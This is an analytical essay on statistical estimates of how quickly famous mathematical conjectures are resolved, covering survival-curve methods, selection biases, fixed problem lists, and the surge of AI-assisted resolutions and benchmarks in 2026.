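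A Kaplan–Meier curve reaches zero only if mathematicians have resolved the oldest case in the data. Since this curve reaches zero, the list can't have included an open conjecture more than 750 years old. It also can't have included the honeycomb conjecture with its ancient date, because that one took more than 2,000 years to resolve.

Bergal warns that the far end of the curve is based on few data points. By a rough calculation, if a list of 150 conjectures had a half-life of 117 years and the number posed grew by 2% a year, the rate Hisano and Sornette found, about 41 would have reached age 50 while still open, about 11 would have reached 100, and only about one would have reached 200. Real lists contain more old problems than this, because the famous ones from before 1850 are still famous. Even so, most of the curve's length must depend on a handful of conjectures.

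Fitting a line to the logarithm gives those few conjectures a lot of influence. Resolving one conjecture lowers the logarithm by 0.01 when 100 are open, but by 0.41 when only three are left. LOGEST gives both points the same weight, although chance affects the later one far more.

### What maximum likelihood would do differently

Maximum likelihood is the standard alternative. It chooses the rate under which the observed data would have been most probable, and it works directly from the individual conjectures, without a survival curve:

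1. Under the memoryless model, the probability of a resolution at age t is proportional to h × e^(−ht).
2. The probability that a conjecture is still open at age t is e^(−ht).
3. Multiplying these for all the conjectures gives h^d × e^(−hT), where d is the number resolved and T is the total number of years that all of them, resolved or not, have spent open.
4. This product is largest when h = d/T.

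The estimated yearly rate of resolution is the number of resolutions, d, divided by the total years open, T. For the seven problems, this is the 4/1,455 calculated earlier, which gives a half-life of 252 years, compared with 220 from the line. The method can also handle the conjecture that lasted 750 years, which would add one to d and 750 to T.

Maximum likelihood also gives the precision of the estimate. The typical relative error in the rate is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of resolutions. It is 13% with 60 resolutions but 50% with four, so the seven problems provide very little information about the rate.

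The two methods should nearly agree on a long list if the memoryless model is right, but they can differ a lot if the average rate falls with age. Suppose the share still open after t years is 100/(100 + t), as in the mixture of easy and hard conjectures whose average rate starts at 1%. A line fitted to the logarithm of that share at evenly spaced ages up to 600 years gives a rate of about 0.3%. Maximum likelihood, applied to a list that grows by 2% a year, gives about 0.8%, because most of the years on such a list belong to young conjectures. AI Impacts' curve probably had more steps at the ages where resolutions were common, which would reduce the difference. The close fit that Bergal reports also suggests the logarithm of the curve was not far from straight. But a rate that falls with age would still have lowered AI Impacts' estimate of the rate.

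### Why similar lists give different rates

Hisano and Sornette estimated a rate of 1% a year, 1.7 times AI Impacts' 0.59%, although both lists came from Wikipedia. Growth in how many conjectures are posed can't explain the gap, because Hisano and Sornette included it in their simulation and the Kaplan–Meier estimator allows for it.

Chance is unlikely to explain the 70% difference either. They fitted their rate to 42 solved conjectures, which implies an error of about 15%. If AI Impacts had a similar number, two independent lists would typically differ by about 20%, and rarely by 70%. The lists must also have had many conjectures in common, which makes chance an even less likely explanation.

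Hisano and Sornette's decision to drop every case under 20 years doesn't explain the gap either. Including those cases would have made their rate 1.43%, even further from AI Impacts' figure.

Dates are a matter of judgement too. Hisano and Sornette left out 16 conjectures that they could not date exactly, but a researcher could have estimated the years instead. MacTutor notes that even Goldbach's letter refined a conjecture he had already stated. But moving one starting date by a few years hardly changes a total of thousands of years. Raising the mean from 100 years to 169 would require adding 69% to the total years open, which no reasonable disagreement about dates could do.

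The choice of conjectures can have a much larger effect, especially the balance between solved and open ones. Hisano and Sornette used Wikipedia's "List of conjectures", which includes both. The forecaster Nuño Sempere compiled 206 open conjectures from Wikipedia's "List of unsolved problems in mathematics" (Sempere 2023, *Measure is unceasing*). He kept only conjectures with a full Wikipedia page or a substantial section in another article, and skipped the section on combinatorial games and many conjectures about primes. He estimated dates he could not find and used the oldest version of any problem with several equivalent forms.

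When the number of conjectures grows by 2% a year, the memoryless model implies a rate of 0.02 times the number solved divided by the number open. Combining the 60 solved conjectures of Hisano and Sornette with the 206 open ones that Sempere found gives

0.02 × 60/206 = 0.58%

This is almost exactly the AI Impacts figure. The match is a coincidence, since AI Impacts did not build its list this way and the two sets of conjectures come from different years. But it shows that switching from one Wikipedia page to another could produce the whole gap. The gap most likely arose because AI Impacts had more open conjectures for each solved one, and perhaps partly because of how it fitted the line. If so, neither rate is a mistake, because they describe different collections of problems and "famous conjecture" is too vague a term to determine which collection is the right one.

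### Testing the rates on a fixed list

Tracking a fixed list of open conjectures would avoid the problem of balancing solved and open ones, because every conjecture on it starts out open. Sempere compiled his list of 206 for this kind of tracking, and planned to count how many had been resolved after three, five and ten years. He wanted to test Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has not happened in n years a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next year. A conjecture posed 30 years ago would have about a 3% chance of being resolved, and one posed 200 years ago about 0.5%. Under this rule, the chance that a conjecture stays open for x more years is (n + 1)/(n + 1 + x), which is nearly the same as the Doomsday formula that Lipton and Regan applied to P versus NP.

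The same list could test the two constant rates. For 206 open conjectures, the expected numbers of resolutions are:

| Years ahead | At 0.59% a year | At 1% a year | Laplace's rule (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 to 16 |
| 5 | 6 | 10 | 11 to 24 |
| 10 | 12 | 20 | 23 to 40 |

Laplace's rule predicts many more resolutions because it gives young conjectures a high chance of being resolved, starting at 50% in the first year. If the rule is wrong, the list could therefore show it fairly soon. It would take much longer to tell whether the annual rate is 0.59% or 1%. After ten years, about 6 to 18 resolutions would be unsurprising at the lower rate, and about 12 to 28 at the higher one, so a count of 15 would be consistent with both.

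## Which conjectures get counted, and how does that distort the rate?

AI Impacts and Hisano and Sornette could count only conjectures that were on Wikipedia by the 2010s, which left out many that mathematicians had settled quickly or lost interest in. Bergal therefore describes her half-life as "conditioned on being remembered as a notable conjecture". She says especially hard conjectures may be more notable, which would make the measured rate too low. She also says old conjectures may be more likely to be remembered if someone solved them, and that people probably remember recent solutions best. Both would make the rate too high.

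### Fame through resistance

A conjecture proved within two years usually becomes a theorem in a paper, and few people remember it was ever open. If good mathematicians fail to settle a conjecture for decades, it gets a name, a literature and eventually a Wikipedia page. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) describes its million-dollar problems as questions that had withstood every attempt for many years. A list of such problems underestimates the rate at which conjectures in general are solved.

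Hisano and Sornette suspected that their list, taken from Wikipedia, lacked many conjectures with short and middling waits, and their figures for open conjectures suggest how many are missing. Only four of the 84 were under 20 years old. Among the other 80, the number at each age fell by about 2% per year of age, starting from about 1.6 at age 20. Younger conjectures should be at least that common, because mathematicians have posed more of them each year and have had less time to solve them. A complete list would therefore have contained at least 32 open conjectures under 20 years old, eight times as many as Wikipedia's. The missing ones are just not famous yet. Fast solving in the first two decades can't explain the shortage, because the list also lacks most of the conjectures that will still be open at age 20.

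A made-up example shows how strongly picking problems that have stayed unsolved can select for hard ones. Suppose mathematicians pose 1,000 problems in the same year. 900 are easy, with a 10% chance of being solved each year, and 100 are hard, with a 0.5% chance, so the average chance is about 9% a year. Suppose a problem becomes famous after 30 years unsolved.

1. An easy problem lasts 30 years with probability 0.9³⁰, or 4.2%, so about 38 of the 900 become famous.
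2. A hard problem lasts that long with probability 0.995³⁰, or 86%, so about 86 of the 100 become famous.
3. The average yearly chance for these 124 problems is (38 × 10% + 86 × 0.5%) / 124 = 3.4%.

Hard problems made up a tenth of the original group but more than two thirds of the famous one. Applying the 3.4% rate to a newly posed problem would underestimate its chance of being solved by a factor of almost three. But 3.4% is the right average for a problem that has just become famous.

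### The years before a problem was famous

The rate also comes out too low if we count the 30 years before a conjecture became famous as time when it could have been solved. A conjecture solved during those years would never have become famous. Medical researchers call such a period immortal time.

Suppose a researcher studies the 124 famous problems 100 years after they were posed. By then, mathematicians have solved about 64, including nearly all the easy ones. The 124 problems have spent a total of about 5,470 years open since becoming famous, so the rate is 64/5,470, or 1.2% a year. This is lower than 3.4% because the easy problems are soon solved and the hard ones account for most of the years. If the researcher instead counts from when the problems were posed, each one adds another 30 years in which it could not have been solved. The total rises to about 9,200 years and the rate falls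 to 0.7%.

This effect shows up slightly in the published data. Mathematicians solved 18 of the 144 conjectures on Hisano and Sornette's original list less than 20 years after they were posed. That is roughly 0.7% a year for the first two decades, compared with the 1% that Hisano and Sornette fitted after dropping those cases. Dropping them avoided most of the error, provided that conjectures usually become famous within 20 years. AI Impacts started every conjecture at age zero, so its survival curve probably falls too slowly at first, which may be a small part of why its rate is lower.

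The Kaplan–Meier estimator can handle the problem if each conjecture enters the count only at the age when it became famous, but hardly anyone records when that happened.

### Remembered solutions and forgotten ones

A question from 1850 may be remembered as a named theorem if someone answered it, but forgotten if nobody did and people lost interest in its subject. The old conjectures we still know about would then include too many solved ones, which would make the estimated rate of solution too high.

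A solution can also make a young conjecture famous. If a list were complete and conjectures were solved at a constant rate of 1% a year, it would have about twice as many open conjectures under 20 years old as conjectures solved within 20 years. Hisano and Sornette's list had four such open conjectures and 18 solved ones.

Bergal adds that people's better memory for recent solutions matters only because the number of new conjectures per year has probably changed. That is reasonable if we consider only how long the solved conjectures took. If new conjectures appeared at a steady rate, every period would have the same mix of quick and slow solutions, so it wouldn't matter which period people remembered best. But a survival curve also depends on the ratio of solved to open conjectures, so over-representing recent solutions makes the curve fall too fast even when that rate is steady.

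People also forget solutions, which has the opposite effect. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems in letters and in more than 1,000 papers. Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website in 2023, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems on the site changed from open to solved, but mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier. On Christmas Day 2025, a student named Kevin Barreto posted an AI-generated proof for problem 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper. The next month, a team led by Google DeepMind reported forgotten solutions to nine more problems.

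Counting problems as open when they have already been solved makes the rate too low. This error is probably rare for the best-known conjectures, since people notice when one of those is solved.

### Which date, and which version?

P versus NP is 15 years older if dated from Gödel's 1956 letter instead of Cook's 1971 paper. A difference like that hardly affects a rate based on a long list. Mathematicians also often change a problem after posing it, which can affect the rate more.

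The Poincaré conjecture has several versions, and the time it took to settle depends on which one is counted. Smale (1998), in *Mathematical Problems for the Next Century*, recounts that Henri Poincaré announced a proof of a general statement in 1900, found a counterexample in 1904, and then posed the three-dimensional question that now has his name. Mathematicians later extended the question to higher dimensions. Smale answered it for five dimensions and above in 1960, Michael Freedman answered it for four in 1982, and Grigori Perelman proved the original three-dimensional case in 2003. Poincaré's first version lasted four years, while the later ones took 56, 78 and 99 years, counting from 1904. Lists usually give the 99 years because the three-dimensional version was the last to be settled and is the most famous. Choosing the hardest version lowers the rate.

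Mathematicians may also replace a conjecture when they disprove it. In 1957 Warren Hirsch asked whether, on any flat-faced shape with n faces in d dimensions, one can get from any corner to any other by following at most n − d edges. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Francisco Santos found an exception in 2010, which needed 5% more steps than Hirsch's limit. Mathematicians then turned to a weaker conjecture, that some polynomial in n and d is always a large enough limit. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI disproved this one too, on 24 November 2026. A researcher could count this as one conjecture that took 53 years, one that took 69, or two separate conjectures.

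Sometimes mathematicians settle only part of a problem. The sum-product conjecture is, roughly, that any set of numbers must produce either many different sums or many different products. In 2026 Bloom and three colleagues disproved a version for real numbers, but according to Quanta Magazine, the conjecture for whole numbers is still open.

Counting the parts of a problem separately can change a result considerably. In May 2026, another team at Google DeepMind reported that its AI agent had resolved nine of 353 open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that the 353 were formal statements, some of them parts or variants of the same problem. The nine resolved statements came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved. Scoring each part separately usually raises the rate because the easier parts count as successes, while counting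 a problem as solved only when every part is solved lowers it.

### Years of effort

A conjecture's age includes years in which nobody worked on it. If Erdős posed a problem in 1950, everyone soon forgot it, and Bloom's website revived it in 2023, a solution in 2026 would count as taking 76 years, even though mathematicians might have worked on it for only three. The solution rate per calendar year is then much lower than the rate per year of effort, and a forecaster needs the rate per year of effort to predict how long a problem under constant study will take.

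Bloom writes, in his paper with Adamczewski, that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved were "obscure, forgotten by human mathematicians until the website popularised them". Their solutions were straightforward variations on known techniques. He makes an exception for three problems that were famous in their fields and that mathematicians had written many papers on before AI solved them. One of these is the unit distance problem of 1946, about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

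Bloom's site also suggests that the rate can be much higher for problems that didn't become famous by staying unsolved. The site had nearly 1,000 problems by August 2025. Even if all of them had been there and open since the start of 2024, 111 changes of status in 20 months would come to almost 7% a year, at least six times the rate for famous conjectures. The rediscovered solutions inflate this figure. So does the attention the site brought to neglected problems, but that effect is relevant too, because a problem's chances of being solved depend on how many people are working on it.

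Famous conjectures are harder than average, which lowers the rate at which they are solved, but fame also draws more people to work on them, which raises it. These effects partly cancel. The published rates combine the two, so they can't show how long an equally hard problem would stay unsolved if few people worked on it.

### Hilbert's problems as a fixed list

Choosing the problems in advance avoids much of this distortion. Adamczewski and Bloom did so for their test of AI systems, because an announced success without a record of the failures is only "a numerator without a denominator". Sempere's list of open conjectures is also fixed, but it dates from 2023, while Hilbert's 23 problems date from 1900 and already have more than a century of results. Later compilers could not add a problem to Hilbert's list because it had proved hard, or leave one out because someone had solved it quickly.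 Because the count starts in 1900 for every problem, it also includes no immortal time.

Three of the problems are too vague to score. The fourth is to study geometries in which straight lines are the shortest paths, the sixth is to treat the axioms of physics mathematically, and the twenty-third is to develop the calculus of variations further. Leaving these out gives 20 problems.

Even for Hilbert's problems, the number resolved depends on the scoring rules. A strict count includes only problems that mathematicians have fully answered, and dates each one by when its last part was answered. It gives ten resolutions by 2000: problems 3 (1900), 11 (1924), 17 (1927), 7 (1934), 19 (1957), 14 (1958), 1 (1963), 10 (1970), 21 (1989) and 18 (1998). Problem 1 is the continuum hypothesis, which counts as resolved although it can't be proved or disproved from the usual axioms.

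A lenient count adds three problems that have a major result but no agreement that it answers Hilbert's question. They are the second, on the consistency of arithmetic (1936); the fifth, on continuous groups (1953); and the thirteenth, on equations of the seventh degree (1957). The lenient count also dates problem 21, on differential equations, to 1908, when Josip Plemelj gave a positive answer. The strict count uses 1989, when Andrei Bolibrukh showed that a stricter version of the statement is false.

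| Years after 1900 | Resolved, strict count | Resolved, lenient count | Expected at 0.59% a year | Expected at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 4 | 6 | 5.1 | 7.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 13 | 8.9 | 12.6 |

Dividing the number of resolutions by the total years the problems were open up to 2000 gives 10/1,520, or 0.66% a year, for the strict count and 13/1,285, or 1.0% a year, for the lenient one. These rates almost exactly match the range from Wikipedia's lists. The closeness is partly luck, because with so few resolutions each rate has a typical error of about 30%. Still, the match makes it unlikely that selection has distorted the rate for famous problems by a factor of five or ten.

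Seven of the 20 problems (9, 11, 12, 15, 16, 20 and 22) call for a broad theory or a general description, so it is hard to say when they are solved. Excluding them raises the rate to between 1.0% and 1.8% a year, since mathematicians had resolved between nine and twelve of the other 13 by 2000. But removing problems with hindsight brings back some of the selection that a fixed list was meant to prevent. A problem may look precise today only because its solution led experts to agree on what it meant, as happened with the fifth.

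Hilbert's problems were not a random sample either. He was one of the leading mathematicians of his time and chose problems he thought important. Most of them were not widely known until he published them. The list then attracted more effort than an ordinary problem would have received, which probably raised the rate at which they were solved.

Another fixed list gives a very different rate. In 1982 William Thurston published 24 problems, mostly about three-dimensional spaces, and mathematicians resolved 22 of them within 30 years. Under the memoryless model, that is about 8% a year. Thurston chose questions from a field he was transforming, and many people were working on it. Fixing the list in advance prevents later events from affecting which problems get counted, but the rate still depends on who chose the problems and why.

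### Smale's problems

Smale published a list of 18 problems for the twenty-first century in 1998. He wanted simple statements, preferably with a yes-or-no answer, and chose problems he knew personally and thought important for mathematics. MathWorld's *Smale's Problems* classes two as open-ended research programmes, which leaves 16 to score. The two are the eighth, on how prices change in an economy, and the eighteenth, on the limits of intelligence.

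Mathematicians had resolved three of the 16 by 2018. Warwick Tucker settled the question of the Lorenz attractor, an example of chaotic motion, in 2002, and Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture in 2003. The third was problem 17, on solving systems of polynomial equations quickly on average. In 2008, Carlos Beltrán and Luis Miguel Pardo gave a method that uses random choices, and by 2017 Pierre Lairez had removed the need for randomness. Three resolutions in 20 years give a rate of 1.0% a year, but three is far too few to distinguish that from 0.6%.

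Four more resolutions came in 2026. In July, a counterexample in three dimensions disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one polynomial transformation can be reversed by another. In November, the Riemann hypothesis was proved, and Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down. Kalai reports that in the same month OpenAI found a method for linear programming, which means finding the best solution under linear constraints. The number of steps the method needs grows only as a polynomial in the number of variables and constraints.

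A strict scorer might reject two of these, leaving five resolutions out of 16 instead of seven. According to MathWorld, the Jacobian conjecture is still open in the plane. Smale asked for a linear programming method that works on real numbers, but OpenAI solved the closely related problem for fractions. At the earlier rate of 1% a year, the 13 problems still open in 2018 should produce about one resolution every eight years. In 2026 alone there were between two and four, and AI systems did much of the work on all of them.

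## Has the rate changed with more mathematicians and with AI?

Before 2026, mathematicians seem to have resolved famous conjectures at a fairly steady rate of 0.6% to 1% a year. This is surprising because the number of mathematicians was growing the whole time.

### More mathematicians and more conjectures

Hisano and Sornette assumed that the number of mathematicians grew by about 2% a year. At that rate, there would have been about 20 times as many in 2000 as in 1850 (e^(0.02 × 150) ≈ 20), and one would expect a problem to have had a much better chance of being solved in 2000. If the chance was 1% in both years, each mathematician seems to have become only a twentieth as productive.

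The puzzle disappears if the additional mathematicians worked on additional conjectures. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that there were 200 mathematicians and 20 open conjectures in 1850, and 4,000 and 400 in 2000. Each conjecture then has ten people working on it in both years. If each has a 1% chance of being resolved in a given year, mathematicians resolve on average 0.2 conjectures in 1850 and four in 2000, or one per 1,000 researcher-years in both cases.

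This explanation works less well for a problem that everyone in the profession knows. If the effort spent on the Riemann hypothesis grew twentyfold while its chance of being solved each year stayed at 1%, a year of one person's work added a twentieth as much to that chance in 2000 as in 1850. That is possible, because people tend to try the most promising approaches first. Checking it would require a record of how many people worked on each conjecture.

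Hisano and Sornette's growth curves suggest that the rate at which open conjectures are solved rose, although they went on to fit a constant rate. Between 1850 and 2000, the number of conjectures posed each year grew by about 2% annually, while the number solved grew by about 3.5%. If the number of open conjectures also grew by about 2% a year, each one's chance of being solved in a given year rose by about 1.5% annually, doubling about every 46 years.

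A small part of the difference arises only because a new list has few conjectures to solve. If the list had been empty in 1850 and every conjecture had a constant 1% chance of being solved each year, the number solved annually would have grown by about 2.2% a year during the twentieth century. The rest may reflect better methods, or people's better memory for recent solutions, which Bergal described.

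Kang and colleagues found no statistically significant trend in how long conjectures take to be proved. They took about 60 conjectures proved since 1960, averaged the waiting times for each year in which a proof appeared, and tested the 32 averages. They concluded that mathematical knowledge had grown at a steady pace, even though the number of scientific papers had grown exponentially.

Grouping the conjectures in their table by decade gives a slightly different impression:

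| Decade of proof | Conjectures proved | Median years open |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 10 | 22.5 |
| 1980s | 10 | 24 |
| 1990s | 10 | 20.5 |
| 2000s | 19 | 32 |
| 2010s | 9 | 54 |

The median wait was more than twice as long in the 2010s as in the 1970s. The 2010s group has only nine conjectures, so the difference could be chance. It could also be because conjectures posed and proved recently are not yet famous enough for the list.

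Waiting times are also a poor way to detect a change in the rate. In the memoryless model, every open conjecture has the same chance of being solved in a given year, so the ones solved are a random sample of those that were open. If that chance suddenly rose tenfold, mathematicians would solve ten times as many conjectures that year, but the average age of the solved ones wouldn't change. Kang and colleagues could therefore have found steady waiting times even if the rate had changed a lot.

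The number of proofs per decade is more informative. If the rate had stayed constant while the number of open conjectures grew by 2% a year, ten proofs in the 1970s would have become about 15 in the 1990s, 18 in the 2000s and 22 in the 2010s. The count for the 2000s fits well, but the count for the 2010s is much too low, perhaps because new proofs take time to get onto lists. Together, the two studies are consistent with a rate that halved or doubled over half a century, but neither found a jump comparable to the one that came with AI.

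### The major resolutions of 2026

AI systems contributed to all five of these resolutions:

| Problem | Posed | Resolved in 2026 | Years open | AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | 20 May | 80 | An OpenAI system disproved it |
| Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | 19 July | 87 | Claude found a counterexample in three dimensions |
| Navier–Stokes problem | 1934 | 8 September | 92 | OpenAI's agents found a breakdown |
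| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | 20 November | 167 | Claude worked on the proof with Alpöge |
| VP versus VNP | 1979 | 23 November | 47 | Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI proof |

The starting date for Navier–Stokes is debatable. Jean Leray suggested in 1934 that a smooth flow might break down, but the Clay Mathematics Institute published its exact version of the question only in 2000. Counting from then, the problem was 26 years old. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents, directed by mathematicians at OpenAI, found a case where the equations develop a singularity. Lean confirmed the proof, which concerns a fluid driven by a smooth external force, as the institute's version allows. The proof by Alpöge and Buckmaster followed in November.

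One proof can also resolve several conjectures. In October, DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) reported that OpenAI's model had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how waves spread out, in every dimension. That proof also settled two other well-known conjectures, Kakeya's and Stein's, so counting three independent successes would exaggerate how often AI makes a breakthrough. In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that the model had refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a common assumption about how long certain logical puzzles must take to solve.

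OpenAI's model also solved half of another Millennium problem, by proving that Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists use this type of quantum theory to describe the forces between elementary particles. The problem asks for a rigorous construction of the theory and a proof that it has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero. *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами* (Antipov, 2026) explains that the prize question is still open.

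Checking the existence proof required more than running it through Lean. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, report that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory OpenAI constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They devised stronger tests, which OpenAI's submission passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. On 25 November they released the rest of OpenAI's material, which they had not yet assessed.

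That leaves four Millennium problems wholly or partly open: P versus NP, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, the Hodge conjecture and Yang–Mills. On 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute welcomed the formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it has not yet awarded the prize for that problem or for Navier–Stokes. Its rules require broad acceptance by mathematicians, which the institute expects to come from understanding the proof. This may take a long time. Perelman finished posting his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2003, and the institute awarded him the prize in 2010. The date of the proof is therefore better than the date of the prize for measuring how long a problem stayed open.

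### What the Millennium problems show about the rate

The seven Millennium problems are a useful test because the Clay Mathematics Institute fixed the list in 2000. All seven were open for about three years, and six were open for the next 17, for a total of 7 × 3 + 6 × 17 = 123 problem-years by the end of 2020.

| Period | Problem-years | Resolutions | Expected at 1/170 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
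| 2000–2020 | 123 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 2021–2025 | 30 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2026 | 6 | 2 | 0.04 |

Up to the end of 2025, there was one resolution in 153 problem-years, or 0.65% a year. This is close to the historical rate, but a single resolution is only weak evidence that the rate hasn't changed.

Then two of the six remaining problems were resolved in a single year. If p is the yearly chance for each problem and the problems are independent, the chance of exactly two resolutions among six is

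15 × p² × (1 − p)⁴

The 15 is the number of ways to choose two problems out of six. With p = 1/170, this comes to 0.00051, or about 1 in 2,000. Including the chance of three or more hardly changes it. At 1% a year, it would be about 1 in 700.

These odds exaggerate the surprise, since 2026 attracts attention because so much happened in it. A fairer measure is the chance that at least one year from 2000 to 2026 would bring two or more resolutions. That chance is about 1 in 70 at the lower rate and 1 in 25 at the higher one, which is still unlikely but much less so than 1 in 2,000.

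Two resolutions are also too few to estimate the new rate precisely. With two successes out of six, a standard 95% confidence interval is about 4% to 78%. Smale's list adds little independent evidence, since the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes are on both lists.

A much larger group of problems points the same way. On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 90 of these were in an AI-generated ranking of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. At the historical rate, mathematicians would resolve three to five problems out of 500 in a year. Not all 90 were solved completely, but 63% of the results in the whole release were complete solutions. If the same share applies to the 90, about 57 were solved completely, more than ten times the number expected in a year.

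This comparison is rough because an AI's ranking of importance is not the same as a list of famous conjectures. But with dozens of solutions instead of two, the increase is hard to attribute to luck.

### Tests that count the failures

The mathematician Terence Tao warned about this kind of evidence in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. Adamczewski and Bloom quote his complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not". Someone who hears that AI has solved two Millennium problems doesn't learn how much computing went into failed attempts on the others. Tao also pointed out that companies often don't disclose their costs, how much mathematicians helped, or how much of a solution was already in the literature.

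Adamczewski and Bloom designed their benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, to avoid most of these problems. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from 652 open problems on his website. He picked those he thought most interesting and difficult, where a human solution would merit a paper in a leading journal. Each AI model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean without human help.

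OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, or 3%. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, resolved none. The scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument but use up its budget before it finishes translating the argument into Lean. This is especially likely if the argument relies on standard results missing from Lean's library.

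Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets. It resolved three more conjectures, bringing the total to five out of 68. Erdős had posed one of the three in 1931 and called it "perhaps my first serious problem".

By early 2026, AI systems had mostly solved easier problems. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system with separate parts for writing, checking and revising proofs. They ran it on 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website listed as open, and it solved four open questions on its own. They found most of the solutions quite elementary, and rated the novelty of three of the four as negligible and the fourth as minor. Another solution was not new, because the problem was almost identical to one that China had used in 2012 to select its Mathematical Olympiad team.

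OpenAI reported that its model had tried about 4,000 research problems, and its October release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). If 63% of the 372 were full solutions, the model fully solved about 234 problems, or 6% of those it tried. Another 27% of the 372 were solutions to special cases. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

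The ten research problems in First Proof (2026), another test from October, were easier in one important respect, because each already had a solution of at most 12 pages. Thirty experts graded the answers, with penalties for wrong ones. GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own, and ProofCouncil, a system built on Astra, solved nine. A system built on Kimi K3, a model whose weights are public, solved none.

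| Test | Problems | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, early 2026 | 700 Erdős problems listed as open | 4 | 0.6% |
| Google DeepMind's formal search, May | 353 formal Erdős statements | 9 | 2.5% |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | 68 selected Erdős conjectures | 2 | 3% |
| OpenAI's internal model, October | about 4,000 open problems | about 234 | 6% |
| First Proof, GPT-6 Astra, October | 10 problems with short known solutions | 7 | 70% |

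The percentages rose partly because the models improved, but the problems and budgets also differ. The 3% on Bloom's selection is more impressive than the 2.5% in the formal search, because Bloom excluded the obscure problems that had made earlier successes easier. The 70% on First Proof shows how much it helps to know in advance that a short solution exists, which nobody knows about an open conjecture.

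These test results are consistent with the resolutions of the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes. OpenAI used far more than $300 worth of computing on Navier–Stokes, and a model that fails on more than 90% of problems can still solve hundreds if it tries thousands.

### Measuring success per attempt and per dollar

The yearly chance of a solution is roughly the number of attempts in a year multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds. When only people worked on conjectures, the number of attempts changed slowly, so a rate per year was a reasonable summary. An AI company can now make thousands of attempts at once. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most of its October results came from giving a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took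 as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time.

If the company had made twice as many attempts on similar problems, it would probably have solved about twice as many that year. If it had waited until January, the solutions would have counted towards 2027. Either would have changed the yearly rate without making the model better or the problems easier.

A rate per attempt separates how good the model is from how often people use it. But attempts vary in length, so their cost matters too. On FrontierMath Erdős, $300 bought a 3% chance of a resolution, or about $10,000 per resolution. Including the additional attempts, the total was more than $220,000 for five resolutions, or about $44,000 each. The additional attempts therefore produced more resolutions, but at a much higher cost for each one.

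OpenAI's October release may have cost a similar amount per solution. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result used $100 to $1,000 of computing, not counting failed attempts. The model tried about 17 problems for every one it fully solved, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each full solution cost about $1,700 to $17,000. The largest results cost more. OpenAI has said its proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from its standard procedure.

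Costs can also fall quickly. In First Proof's previous round, an OpenAI model solved five of ten problems for $117, or about $23 per solution. In October, GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36, or about $5 each. The two rounds used different problems, so easier questions could explain some of the drop.

Even a rate per attempt can't simply be multiplied by the number of attempts on the same problem. In Adamczewski and Bloom's repeated runs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on the five conjectures it resolved, and in none of 172 attempts on 56 of the others. If every attempt on every problem had the same chance, the successes would be spread much more evenly. Most of these conjectures seem to be either within the model's reach, so that a few attempts are enough, or well beyond it.

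The increase in 2026 could therefore come partly from a backlog. Mathematicians may have overlooked solutions that needed only known methods, and AI systems are now finding them. For example, OpenAI's model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis by showing that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8. The full Riemann hypothesis is that every nontrivial zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts, but the model's proof only combined known ones in a surprising way.

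Suppose that 200 famous conjectures are open and that a current model can solve 40 of them by combining known ideas. If a company runs the model on all 200, the rate for that year is 20%. The next year, the same model solves none of the remaining 160, and the rate falls back to the 1% or so that human mathematicians achieve.

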